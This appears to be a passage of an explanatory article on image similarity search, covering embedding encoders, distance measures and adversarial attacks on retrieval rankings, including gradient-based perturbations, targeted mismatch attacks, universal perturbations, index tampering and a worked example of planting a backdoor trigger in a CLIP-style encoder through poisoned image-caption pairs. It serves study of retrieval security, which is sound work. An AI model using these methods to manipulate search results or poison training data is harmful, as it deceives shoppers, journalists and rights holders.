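# Image similarity search and the adversarial manipulation of its results

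## How a search system ranks images by learned distance

Image similarity search finds pictures by their visual content, so they don't need captions or tags. A user supplies a photograph, and the system returns the stored pictures that most resemble it. Shops use it to identify a product from a snapshot, and other services use it to trace copies of an image or look for one face among many. The stored collection is called the gallery, the image or text a user searches with is the query, and each gallery item is a candidate for the list of results.

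In most current systems, a neural network turns each picture into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the system treats two pictures as similar when the distance between their lists is small. Someone who makes small, calculated changes to a picture's pixels can move its list far from the original, which changes the search results while the picture looks much the same to a person. Which changes succeed, and against which systems, depends on how the ranking works.

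### One search from query to results

The network that does the conversion is called the encoder, and the vector it produces (an ordered list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions) is called the embedding. Before anyone searches, the operator runs the whole gallery through the encoder and stores the embeddings in an index. *From Pixels to Purchase* (2026) describes a search engine for home goods that does this offline with the pictures in its product catalogue. When a shopper uploads a photograph of, say, a living room, an object detector picks out the separate items, the encoder turns each into an embedding, and the system searches the index for products with nearby embeddings.

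As *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the system then computes a similarity score between the query and every gallery item, sorts the items from highest to lowest score, and returns the first k. These top-k results are usually all that a user sees. The query can be a sentence if a text encoder and an image encoder have learned to place their outputs in a common space. It can also consist of several images. The method in *Visual Search Augmented Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Attribute Value Extraction from Product Videos* (2026) takes key frames from a video, scores each frame against every catalogue picture, averages the scores and selects the top k.

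### Two measures of distance, one order

Two measures of nearness dominate. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points u and v:

d(u, v) = ‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

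In general the two measures can disagree, since a long vector and a short one may point in the same direction and still lie far apart. Most systems remove the disagreement by scaling every embedding to length one. Then

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

and a larger cosine always goes with a smaller distance, so that both measures put the candidates in the same order. Govindappa (2026), in *Visual Product Search Benchmark*, a comparison of eleven encoders by the German visual-search firm nyris, uses this fact: with every vector at length one, the dot product alone settles the ranking.

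In a two-dimensional example, the query is on the unit circle at 0°, and three candidates, A, B and C, are on it at 10°, 25° and 60°.

| Candidate | Angle | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10° | 0.985 | 0.174 | 1 |
| B | 25° | 0.906 | 0.433 | 2 |
| C | 60° | 0.500 | 1.000 | 3 |

A system with k = 2 shows A and B, and the user never learns that C exists. Real embeddings have 128 to about 3,000 dimensions. The arithmetic is the same, but an image can move in far more directions.

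### How an encoder learns what is near

Nobody specifies by hand what makes two pictures alike. The encoder acquires its distances from examples. One long-standing method, which much of the research on attacks also uses, takes three pictures at a time: a query q, a positive p that ought to lie near it, and a negative n that ought not to. For such a triplet Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

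L(q, p, n) = [β + d(q, p) − d(q, n)]₊

The term d(q, p) is the distance between the embeddings of the query and the positive, which training reduces. The distance to the negative, d(q, n), is subtracted, so training increases it. The margin β is a fixed number that sets how much farther from the query the negative must be than the positive. The bracket with the small plus sign replaces values below zero with zero, so a triplet that already satisfies the margin leaves the encoder unchanged.

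With A as the positive, B as the negative and β = 0.2, the loss is max(0, 0.2 + 0.174 − 0.433) = 0, because B is already farther away than A by more than β. If B is the positive in the training data and A is the negative, the loss is 0.2 + 0.433 − 0.174 = 0.459, and training moves B closer and A farther away.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) described a face-recognition system that used the same loss with squared distances and a margin of 0.2. The squared distances to A and B are 0.030 and 0.187, so the first triplet now has a loss of 0.043 and training continues to separate them. Schroff and colleagues also found that the choice of triplets mattered a great deal, because most random ones satisfy the margin from the start and contribute nothing to training. They searched each batch of about 1,800 faces for negatives that were too close. Using the closest ones early in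 training could collapse the model, so that it gave the same output for every face. They therefore preferred negatives that were farther away than the positive but still inside the margin.

Triplets need someone to say which pictures belong together. Contrastive image-text training gets that information from the web, where pictures already come with words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained the model CLIP on them. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs. An image encoder and a text encoder turn them into N embeddings each, and the program computes the cosine similarity of all N × N combinations. N of these are real pairs, whose similarity training raises; the other N² − N are wrong, and training lowers theirs. For image i the loss is

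ℓᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and text j, and τ, the temperature, is a number that sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. The same formula applies to each text against all the images, and the program averages the two. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion wrong combinations in a single step.

Suppose the query in the example is an image and A, B and C are texts, of which A is the correct match. At τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.754 for A. It would be 0.246 for B and 0.001 for C. Of the two wrong texts, the loss therefore corrects almost entirely for B, the near miss. This automatically achieves much of what Schroff and colleagues had to do by selecting triplets.

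### The encoders of 2025 and 2026

The usual measure for comparing encoders is Recall@k (R@k), the share of test queries with at least one correct item in the top k. Govindappa uses this definition, but Zhang and colleagues use the share of a query's correct items that appear in the top k, averaged over all queries. If a query has four correct items and one is in the top five, it counts as a full success under the first definition and as 25 per cent under the second. The two definitions agree when each query has exactly one correct item.

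SigLIP, a family of models from Google, replaced CLIP's loss with a sigmoid loss. CLIP's loss divides one probability among all the candidates in a batch, whereas SigLIP's treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no decision on whether the two belong together. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept the sigmoid loss and added training tasks, including captioning and reconstructing masked parts of an image. The training data contained 10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages, and the released models range from 86 million to about a billion parameters. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, R@1 for finding the image that fits a text was 33.1 per cent with CLIP and 52.1 per cent with a SigLIP 2 model of the same type and input resolution.

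A newer design, used in Google's Gemini Embedding 2, starts from a large language model that already handles images. In Google's own tests, the model reached an R@1 of 62.9 per cent on the same COCO task and 79.4 per cent for image-to-image search in a gallery of 200,000 pictures (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). The best of the three rival or older models in the image-to-image comparison reached 69.5 per cent. Gemini Embedding 2 places text, images, audio and video in one space of 3,072 dimensions, but it is trained with the familiar contrastive loss over cosine similarities, with the other items in the batch as negatives.

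Older encoders are still in use. *M³-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pictures, uses CLIP to retrieve the ten closest entries from its knowledge base. This matters to anyone who studies attacks because CLIP's parameters are public.

High scores on public test sets also hide how often a search system fails when nobody is attacking it. One of the harder galleries in Govindappa's comparison holds computer renderings of 12,531 screws, bolts, clips and similar parts, many of which differ only in tiny details, and the queries are photographs from real industrial settings. The best general-purpose encoder, Meta's DINOv3, which learns from images without any text, ranked a correct part first in 26.4 per cent of searches. The firm's own model did so in 63.4 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent on a public set of online products. Because the firm tested its own model on private data, the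 results are weak evidence of how the competing models rank. They are more credible as evidence that the task is difficult, and the damage from an attack should be measured as the errors it adds to this baseline.

### Searching millions of vectors

Govindappa compared each query with every gallery item, which is rarely practical for a large service. Approximate nearest-neighbour search organises the vectors beforehand, for example into clusters, and then examines only the most promising part of the gallery. It is much faster but sometimes misses a true neighbour. Memory is the other constraint. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data* (2026), a paper on image search in weather records, describes product quantisation as a standard remedy in vector databases. This method cuts each vector into segments and stores, for each one, only the index of the closest entry in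 a small table of typical segments, with little loss of search quality. Binary codes compress further by reducing each picture to a short string of zeros and ones.

The Japanese second-hand marketplace Mercari combines these parts in its recommendations. In *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models*, Yada, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) trained a SigLIP model further on a million pairs of product pictures and titles, then compressed its embeddings from 768 numbers to 128. At four bytes a number, this would reduce storage for 20 million items from about 61 gigabytes to 10, and ranking quality fell by only 2.3 per cent on their main measure. When a seller lists an item, the system computes and stores its embedding. When a buyer opens the listing, the system uses that embedding as the query for an approximate search over tens of millions of others,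 so a seller's picture serves as both query and candidate. In a live comparison with the previous encoder, clicks on recommended items rose by 50 per cent.

At Mercari, the approximate search returns only a pool of candidates. A filter then removes items whose price differs greatly from that of the query item, and a second ranking step reorders the rest by how similar their categories are. *OneVision* (2025) describes the same general pattern in large industrial systems, such as those built by eBay, Alibaba, JD.com and Pinterest, where approximate search assembles the candidates and later stages refine and personalise their order. An item whose embedding lies far from the query never enters the pool, while a closer one can still drop out because of its price or category. An attacker who controls an item's embedding therefore has more control over whether it enters the pool than over its final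 place in the list.

### Moving an embedding on purpose

Neither the triplet loss nor the contrastive loss, as given above, has a term for small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels. Such a change is called a perturbation, and it adds r to an image x to move the image's embedding. Researchers limit the perturbation with a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε. Every pixel can change by the full budget at the same time. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, about 3 per cent of the range. Zhang and colleagues allow 16/255.

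The perturbation budget is only a rough measure of whether people will notice a change to an image. Changing pixel values by eight steps may be invisible in a photo of gravel but noticeable in one of a clear sky. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) identified richer measures of perceived similarity as a task for later research.

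Random noise within the budget usually has little effect. The attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value, which the gradient shows. The gradient is a list that gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which a chosen quantity, such as the distance to a target embedding, rises or falls as that value increases. Computing the whole list with backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, takes about as much computation as one training step.

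*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) turned this into an attack of a single step against classifiers, the networks that assign an image to a category. It takes only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the network responds roughly in proportion to each small change, then 150,528 changes that all push its output the same way add up to a large one. The 2014 paper attributed the success of such attacks to this near-linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the underlying assumption and rejected it. An image and its perturbed version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. It is therefore less clear why the attacks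 work. Because of the bends, an attacker also cannot rely on a gradient computed at the original image beyond a short way along the path.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, copes with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. Its loop has two parts:

1. Move: change every pixel value by a small step α, in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss.
2. Clip: return any value that has left the allowed range to the edge of that range.

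In one line, with xₜ for the image after t rounds:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

With a budget of eight intensity levels and a step size of α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 may range from 92 to 108. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would make it 110, so clipping returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 106. A pixel that starts at 3 may range only from 0 to 11, because a valid image can't have negative pixel values.

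Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack on classifiers. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would seldom do much better. They tested this only on two sets of very small images, one of them handwritten digits, but the method has also been used against search systems. Zhang and colleagues run 1,000 rounds of it for each image they alter.

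### Why a rank is harder to attack than a label

An attack on a classifier has a simple aim, which is to make the network mislabel an image. PGD does this by increasing the loss for the correct label until the network's answer changes, which is why Mądry and colleagues have a plus sign where the formula above has a minus. A search system ranks images instead of labelling them, and an image's rank depends on the query and on every other item in the gallery.

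Suppose an attacker wants to raise the rank of C, the candidate at 60°. A perturbation that moves its embedding to 30° cuts its distance from the query from 1.000 to 0.518, but C is still third because B is at 0.433. C's rank changes only when it passes 25° and 10°. Everywhere else the gradient of the rank is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The rank can also change while C stays where it is. Removing A and B from the gallery would put C first, while instead adding a hundred pictures closer to the query would put it 103rd.

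Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the rank by a sum of pairwise comparisons. To raise a candidate c for a query q, the attacker lowers

Σₓ [d(q, c) − d(q, x)]₊

where x runs over the gallery. Each term is a triplet loss without a margin, with c in the role of the positive. For C at 60° the sum is 0.826 + 0.567 = 1.39. At 30° it is 0.43. The rank has not moved, but the loss has fallen by more than two thirds, and PGD can follow it down. The price is information, since the formula calls for the embeddings of the competing items, or for a fair sample of them.

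Computing the perturbation also requires the encoder's gradient. In the white-box setting, the attacker can calculate it because he knows the encoder's architecture and parameters. In the black-box setting, he sees only what the system returns, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two methods. He can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which he owns and uses in place of the hidden target, and rely on transfer, the success of a perturbation made on one model against another. Or he can query the service repeatedly and adjust the image based on the responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that the white-box setting is realistic because many systems use public models such as CLIP. That holds for a service that runs a public encoder unchanged. But an outsider who wants to attack Mercari's encoder can download only the SigLIP model it came from, not the version that Yada and colleagues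 trained further and compressed, so the public model is only a surrogate.

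## Who gains from changed results, and what they can alter

Access to a model like the target's helps an attacker only if he can also get an altered picture into the search. A marketplace seller does this whenever he uploads a listing. Someone who passes off an old photograph as news does it when a journalist searches with that photograph. The seller wants his listing to appear in the results, while the other person wants the original photograph kept out of them.

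### Shopping, news pictures and copyright

*3 ways visual search helps you shop* (Rincon, 2024) describes shoppers using Google Lens, a tool for searching with a picture, to look for outfits and living-room decor or to identify an item in the background of a video. A shopper trying to identify an item may not know its name, so she has little besides the pictures to judge whether the right product is in the results. A seller whose product replaces the right one can win a sale from a rival without the shopper noticing.

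Reverse image search finds where else on the web a picture appears. A journalist who receives a photograph said to show yesterday's flood can look for copies from earlier years, which would prove that the photograph is older. The journalist submits the query, but the person under suspicion supplies the picture and can alter it before publishing it, so that the search doesn't match it to earlier copies. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that a photograph is new. The older copy may also never have been in the gallery, or the approximate search may have missed it.

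Copyright matching compares uploads with a collection of protected works. An infringer gains from a missed match, while a false match can make an honest uploader lose the post or the income from it. These services look for copies of one picture, a narrower task than finding similar pictures. The search engine TinEye, for example, can match heavily edited versions of a picture but doesn't usually return others that only resemble it. In face search, a wrong result can make an innocent person a suspect.

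### How many searches there are

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on Alphabet's third-quarter 2026 earnings call that the company handled more than 50 billion visual searches a month, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. In March, Google vice president Dan Taylor had put the figure for Lens at more than 25 billion, according to Daily Tribune's *Google supercharges search and ads* (2026).

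Usage probably didn't double in little more than half a year. Rincon reported nearly 20 billion Lens searches a month in October 2024, and Blair and Sexton (2025) reported more than 20 billion the following February in *Use Lens to search your screen while you browse on iOS*. On those figures, Lens took about 17 months to grow by a quarter. Pichai's number covers visual searches across Google, and he also described people using pictures in AI Mode, the company's chatbot-style search, so he may have counted more than Lens. An undated Google interview by La Prairie, a Google product manager, gives Lens more than 1.5 billion monthly users and annual growth of 65 per cent. That rate is hard to reconcile with the monthly totals, although "more than" allows for higher numbers.

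The commercial share of Lens searches has been steadier. Rincon classed 20 per cent as related to shopping, and Taylor said that one in five showed commercial intent. At 25 billion searches a month, about five billion could lead to a sale. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *Ask a Techspert*, also describes an update that lets Lens search for multiple items in one picture. A photograph of a furnished room can then produce separate lists of results for lamps, rugs and chairs, with sellers competing for places in each.

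### What a higher place is worth

Position matters most at the cut-off at k. An item just below it gets no clicks from that list, however good a match it is, because users can't see it until it moves above the cut-off.

Within the visible list, the effect of rank is harder to measure. Items near the top usually get more clicks partly because they are better matches, so a simple count of clicks by rank overstates the effect of position. To separate the two, an experimenter has to show the same items in random order and compare each item's clicks across positions. Mercari's live test of a new encoder is good evidence that buyers respond to which items a system selects, but it can't isolate the effect of position because the encoder changed both the items and their order.

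Advertisers' spending gives a rough idea of what visibility is worth. Alphabet earned about $63.3 billion from search and related advertising in the third quarter, according to Free Press Journal, and Google handles about five trillion searches a year, according to Daily Tribune. At that quarterly rate, Alphabet earns roughly five cents a search. The average includes text searches as well as visual ones, and many searches with no commercial value.

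For a single seller, the monthly gain from an attack is

gain = N · (p₂ − p₁) · m

where N is the number of searches in which the item could appear, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a sale per search before and after the attack, and m is the profit on a sale. Suppose that N is 50,000, the item was previously outside the top k, one search in a thousand now leads to a sale, and each sale earns $10. The gain is $500 a month, or one cent a search. The seller can alter his product picture once and spread the cost over all 50,000 searches. Someone who alters shoppers' queries one at a time has to produce each perturbation for less than a cent.

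### Where an attacker can get in

Whoever makes or publishes a picture can alter it before anyone uses it as a search query. They need no access to the search service and can spend days computing the change. It affects only searches that use this picture or a copy of it.

An interceptor alters someone else's query on its way to the service. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a malicious advertising company that does this to promote or impede the sale of particular products. Pictures normally travel over encrypted connections, so the company would probably need software on the shopper's device, such as an app or a browser extension. It would also have to finish before the shopper noticed a delay, which rules out long calculations like the 1,000 rounds that Zhang and colleagues ran for each image. Zhou and colleagues mention a possible shortcut from research on other image systems, called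 universal perturbations, which are single patterns that work on many images. An interceptor could compute one in advance and add it to every query.

On a marketplace, any seller can add pictures to the gallery by listing an item, and in web search any site owner can do so by publishing a page. Large services take in pictures too quickly for people to inspect them all. The visual search system of the Chinese retailer JD.com could handle 80 million database updates an hour in 2018. An altered gallery picture can affect later searches until someone removes it or the operator installs a new encoder and recomputes the embeddings. But it has to work for queries the seller has never seen, so Zhou and colleagues' version of the attack improves the item's rank over a set of queries at once. A seller could assemble such a set from ordinary photographs of similar products.

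Zhou and colleagues also describe a seller who lowers a competitor's product in the results by perturbing its picture. This is much harder, because a seller can't normally edit a rival's listing. He would have to break into the rival's account or supply the picture himself, as a wholesaler does when shops reuse its product photographs. Otherwise, he can push the product out of the top k results by moving his own pictures above it. If the product is at rank r, he needs k − r + 1 pictures. With k = 10, that means ten pictures if the product is in first place and one if it is in tenth.

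Mercari also uses a seller's photo as the query for finding similar items to recommend next to the listing. By altering the photo to shift its embedding, the seller could change which competing items buyers see there, within limits set by the later price and category steps.

An attacker who changes **the encoder's training data or weights** can affect every query and every gallery item. CLIP's training pairs came from the web, so anyone who published a captioned picture could in principle have contributed one. A marketplace that trains its encoder on listings takes the data from its own sellers. Contributing a few examples takes little effort, but the attacker can't be sure that the operator will select them, and he may wait months for the next round of training. The operator's staff or an intruder can change the weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside the network. An attacker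 can also publish a modified copy of a public model and persuade others to download it.

Staff and intruders who can write to the index can change search results without altering any pixels. They can delete an item or overwrite its embedding with one close to popular queries. If the index uses clusters, they can file an item under the wrong one, so that the search rarely examines it. If it uses product quantisation, changing one entry in the table of typical segments shifts the approximate embedding of every item that refers to it. For intruders, breaking in takes the most effort. An operator can check for simple tampering by re-encoding a sample of the stored pictures and comparing the results with the index, provided that the encoder is sound.

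### Five goals

An attacker may want a search to return irrelevant results, return the results for a different image, rank an item higher or lower, or put several items in a chosen order. The first goal is the easiest because any wrong results will do.

The example with three candidates shows how the other goals depend on where the query moves. The gallery stays the same, with A, B and C at 10°, 25° and 60°, and the system shows two results.

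| Query's angle | Full order | Shown to the user | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A, B, C | A, B | Original results |
| 20° | B, A, C | B, A | Same items, reordered |
| 40° | B, C, A | B, C | C promoted, A demoted |
| 60° | C, B, A | C, B | C's own results substituted |

If the gallery also contained an unrelated item D at 90°, a query at 80° would return D and C and neither of the correct items. Moving the query changes its distance to every candidate, so an attacker may be unable to promote C without pushing A out of the results. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar side effect, in which a perturbed photograph of a lamp brings up unrelated items such as shelves and toasters.

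Altering the query also cannot produce every order. A ranks ahead of C only when the query is below 35°, and C ranks ahead of B only when it is above 42.5°, so no query between 0° and 90° produces the order A, C, B. Real embeddings have many more dimensions and allow more orders, but the attacker still has to find one he can reach within his perturbation budget. Altering a gallery picture moves only that picture in the ranking and leaves the relative order of the others unchanged.

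The following table sets the five goals against the four entry points.

| Goal | Query | Gallery images | Training data or weights | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant results | Move the query away from its correct matches | Add items that many unrelated queries return | Damage the encoder, for all pictures or only for marked ones | Delete or scramble entries |
| Another image's results | Move the query close to that image's embedding | Impractical: each result needs its own altered picture | Link a visible mark in the query to the other image's content | Exchange the embeddings of whole groups of items |
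| Promote an item | Move the query towards the item | Move the item towards likely queries | Link a mark in the item's picture to popular content | Overwrite the item's embedding |
| Demote an item | Move the query away from the item | Alter the item's picture, or place others ahead of it | Link the item's distinctive features to unrelated content | Delete the item or misfile it |
| Reorder several items | Move the query to a point that gives the chosen order | Alter several of the pictures | Possible in principle, but hard to control | Overwrite several embeddings |

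Zhou and colleagues cover promotion and demotion through the query and through gallery images, which are four of the table's twenty combinations. The index stores embeddings, so someone who can write any embedding to it can produce any ranking for a known query. Most of the table's entries for the index follow from this.

### Backdoors in the encoder

A backdoor is a hidden response an attacker builds into a model during training. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. In a search system, the trigger would move a picture's embedding to a place the attacker chose in advance.

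Suppose an attacker publishes a hundred photographs of different objects, each with the same small yellow square in one corner and a caption naming a popular shoe brand. If these pairs enter the training data, each training step that includes one uses the contrastive loss to raise the similarity between the picture and its caption. Because the square is the only thing the pictures share, the encoder can reduce its loss on all of them by treating the square as a sign of the brand. If it learns this link, the attacker can later add the square to a picture of his own product to bring it closer to searches for the brand.

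An attacker who has planted a backdoor needs no gradient, no surrogate model and no new calculation for each picture. Normal test scores are unlikely to expose the backdoor, because R@k on pictures without the trigger square may be as good as before. However, the attacker has to act before training begins, and anyone who looks for the square can see it.

How many pairs he needs is less clear and can't be worked out from the loss formula alone. In a collection of 400 million pairs like CLIP's, a hundred planted pairs are one in four million. With batches of 32,768, one pass through the data takes about 12,200 steps, and at most a hundred of them would include a planted pair. In a set of one million, the size that Yada and colleagues used for Mercari's encoder, the same hundred pairs are one in 10,000, a share 400 times as large. So the smaller set could be the easier target, even though the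 encoder has already done most of its learning on a much larger one. But an operator that trains on its own listings has an advantage over one that collects pictures from the web, because it knows which account each picture came from.

### Attacks, laboratory tests and ordinary tricks

Zhou and colleagues present their dishonest sellers and advertising company as hypothetical and don't document a real case. They tested their attacks on five research datasets of images showing handwritten digits, clothing, birds, cars and online products. Such tests can show that an encoder is vulnerable, but not that anyone has manipulated search results in a working shop, where the attacker may not know the encoder and later steps filter and reorder the results.

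Wrong results in a working service are also poor evidence of an attack, because encoders often fail without an attacker, as the nyris comparison showed. To confirm pixel-level manipulation, an investigator would want the uploaded file and a clean version of the same picture. The two should look alike to people but rank very differently, and ordinary resizing or compression shouldn't explain the difference in rank. Showing intent would take further evidence, such as the same pattern in many pictures from one account.

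Much simpler tricks can produce similar results. A seller can copy the photograph of a popular product. If the system processes both files the same way, they get the same embedding and tie in every search based on visual similarity alone. A misleading title or caption can work where a service combines the picture with text. Google's earlier Search by Image tool, for instance, used an image's description when one was available. Someone who recycles an old news photograph can crop it, mirror it or add a border, hoping that the search misses the original.

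A seller has a reason to calculate a perturbation only when tricks such as copying another product's photograph don't serve him. A copied photograph shows the wrong product, so buyers may notice the mismatch or return what they bought, and a duplicate filter can remove the photograph. With a perturbation, he could keep an honest-looking picture of his own product and still have the system rank it as something else. A perturbation appeals to an infringer because it leaves the work intact for its audience, whereas a crop or border would spoil it.

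## Altering the query so that the results are wrong

Turning the query's embedding by 45° reverses the list in the three-candidate example. C is now 15° away, B is 20° away and A is 35° away, so the order changes from A, B, C to C, B, A, although the gallery is unchanged. The attacker needs a way to turn the embedding far enough with changes to the image that people overlook, but doesn't need to know what the gallery contains.

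Researchers have made searches return wrong results by pushing the query's embedding away from its original position, by pulling it towards another picture's embedding, and by computing one pattern that works on many pictures. Most of their tests use mean average precision (mAP), which reflects the whole ranked list. For each correct item, it uses the share of results down to that rank that are correct. If the correct items are at ranks 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 0.75. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all queries, usually given as a percentage.

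### Pushing the query away from its matches

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker a destination that he can compute from the query alone, which is the point exactly opposite its embedding. If u is the original embedding and u′ the altered one, both of length one, their opposite-direction feature attack minimises

‖u′ + u‖² = 2 + 2 cos(u′, u)

This is 4 when the two embeddings coincide and 0 when they point in opposite directions. A candidate with a cosine of 0.9 to the original query would have a cosine of −0.9 to a query at the opposite point, so the ranking would reverse. The attack can succeed with a much smaller turn, as the 45° example shows.

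Attacks on classifiers can also disturb a search, but less directly. Many search encoders learn by sorting training pictures into categories, and a classifier attack lowers the score of the category that seems to fit best. The query usually belongs to none of these categories, and its embedding moves only as a side effect. Zheng and colleagues compared classifier attacks with the opposite-direction attack on Market-1501, a set of photographs of 1,501 pedestrians taken by six cameras on a university campus. The task is to find the same person in other cameras' pictures. With a budget of 16/255, the best classifier attack cut R@1 from 88.6 to 4.9 per cent, but 14.3 per cent of queries still had a correct match in the top ten, compared with 2.9 per cent after the opposite-direction attack.

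The next table gives R@1 under the opposite-direction attack at each budget. It includes a second data set, CUB-200-2011 (pictures of 200 bird species), and a newer pedestrian model that represents parts of the body separately.

| Budget (of 255) | Pedestrians, standard model | Pedestrians, part-based model | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.6 | 92.7 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 82.5 | 88.1 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 26.2 |
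| 8 | 11.0 | 60.6 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 44.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 34.0 | 1.8 |

The part-based model was much more robust, perhaps because the attacker has to disturb several descriptions at once. Against this model, the single-step gradient attack did almost as well as the opposite-direction attack, cutting R@1 to 37.1 per cent at the largest budget, so the opposite-direction attack's advantage depends on the model. The opposite-direction attack takes at most 20 steps, few enough to suit an interceptor who has little time.

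These are white-box results. Zheng and colleagues also computed perturbations on their standard model, a ResNet-50, and tested them on a DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, whose R@1 fell from 90.0 to 10.2 per cent. The perturbations transferred strongly, but both networks had learned the same narrow task, which an attacker can't count on with an unfamiliar service.

### Pulling the query towards another picture

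An attacker who wants particular results has to bring the query close to a particular point. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, start with two pictures. The carrier is the one that people will see, such as a flower, and the target is the one whose results the user wants, such as a tower. The altered picture x minimises

L(x) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(t)) + λ‖x − c‖²

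where f is the encoder, t the target and c the carrier. The first part pulls the embedding towards the target's. The second penalises visible changes to the carrier, and λ sets how heavily.

Tolias and colleagues designed their attack with privacy in mind. A user may want to check whether a sensitive photograph is in a search engine's index without uploading it. She can instead upload a picture of a flower, altered so that the engine returns the results for her photograph. Someone who intercepts a shopper's query could use the same calculation to replace the results with those for another product. Because the attack aims to reproduce the target image's results, a successful one keeps mean average precision (mAP) as high as if the target itself had been the query.

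This method sets no fixed limit ε on how much the picture can change, and matching the target more closely makes the change more visible. Tolias and colleagues measured both the match and the change on Revisited Paris, a set of landmark photographs, using AlexNet, an early convolutional network. With λ = 0, the cosine between the altered picture and its target averaged 0.990, and the mean squared change was 0.0177 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or typically about 34 steps out of 255. The typical change fell to about 13 steps with λ = 1 and about 7 steps with λ = 10, while the cosine fell to 0.956 and 0.767 respectively. Most of the search tests used λ = 0, so they are good evidence that an altered picture of a flower can return a tower's results, but weaker evidence that the picture would still look untouched.

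**Unknown pooling.** Each channel in the last layer of a convolutional network detects a separate feature and produces a grid of numbers. Pooling reduces each grid to one number, and search services can do this in different ways. If a channel has the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, its maximum is 6, its average is 3 and its generalised mean with exponent 3 is 3.98. A channel with 3.98 in all four places has the same generalised mean but a different maximum and average. An attack that matches values under only one kind of pooling can therefore fail when the service uses another.

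Matching every number in every grid would work for all kinds of pooling, but in the tests it also carried the target's shapes into the altered picture, revealing what the user wanted to hide. Tolias and colleagues therefore match each channel's histogram, which records how often each value occurs but not where. For example, the values 6, 1, 3 and 2 have the same histogram as 1, 2, 3 and 6, and so the same maximum, average and generalised mean. On Revisited Paris, an attack fitted to the generalised mean lost 4.4 points of mAP when the system used the average instead. The histogram version lost 0.1 points with the average and no more than 0.8 under any of the five kinds of pooling tested.

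Most services shrink a picture before they encode it, and the attacker may not know to what size. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which can erase a finely grained perturbation, and different programs blend them differently. To allow for this, the attacker can shrink the picture to several sizes in every round of the calculation and add up the losses. Tolias and colleagues also blur the picture slightly before each shrinking. The blur removes the finest detail, so the calculation produces coarser changes that are more likely to survive.

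The blur clearly reduces the attack's effect but does not eliminate it. With a small ResNet as the encoder, the altered pictures lowered mAP on Revisited Paris by less than two points at their original size. When the system shrank them to 512 pixels, mAP fell from 49.7 by 20.7 points without the blur and by 11.9 points with it.

The targeted attack failed on a network that was not used to compute it. Tolias and colleagues computed altered pictures on AlexNet and the small ResNet together, then used them to search with a third network, VGG16. The mAP on Revisited Paris was 54.0 with the original targets and 6.6 with the altered pictures. Zheng and colleagues did find transfer between networks, though their task and networks were different. An attack that only pushes the embedding away from the original succeeds almost wherever the embedding ends up, but a targeted attack has to reach one small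 region, and the pixel changes needed to reach it differ between networks.

### One pattern for many pictures

Both methods need a new calculation for every picture. In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018), Li, Ji and colleagues instead computed a universal perturbation, a single alteration meant to be added to any picture. They trained it on 1,691 photographs to disturb the rankings for all of them.

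Their loss considers the whole list. It builds on a standard measure of ranking quality, discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = Σᵢ (2^yᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

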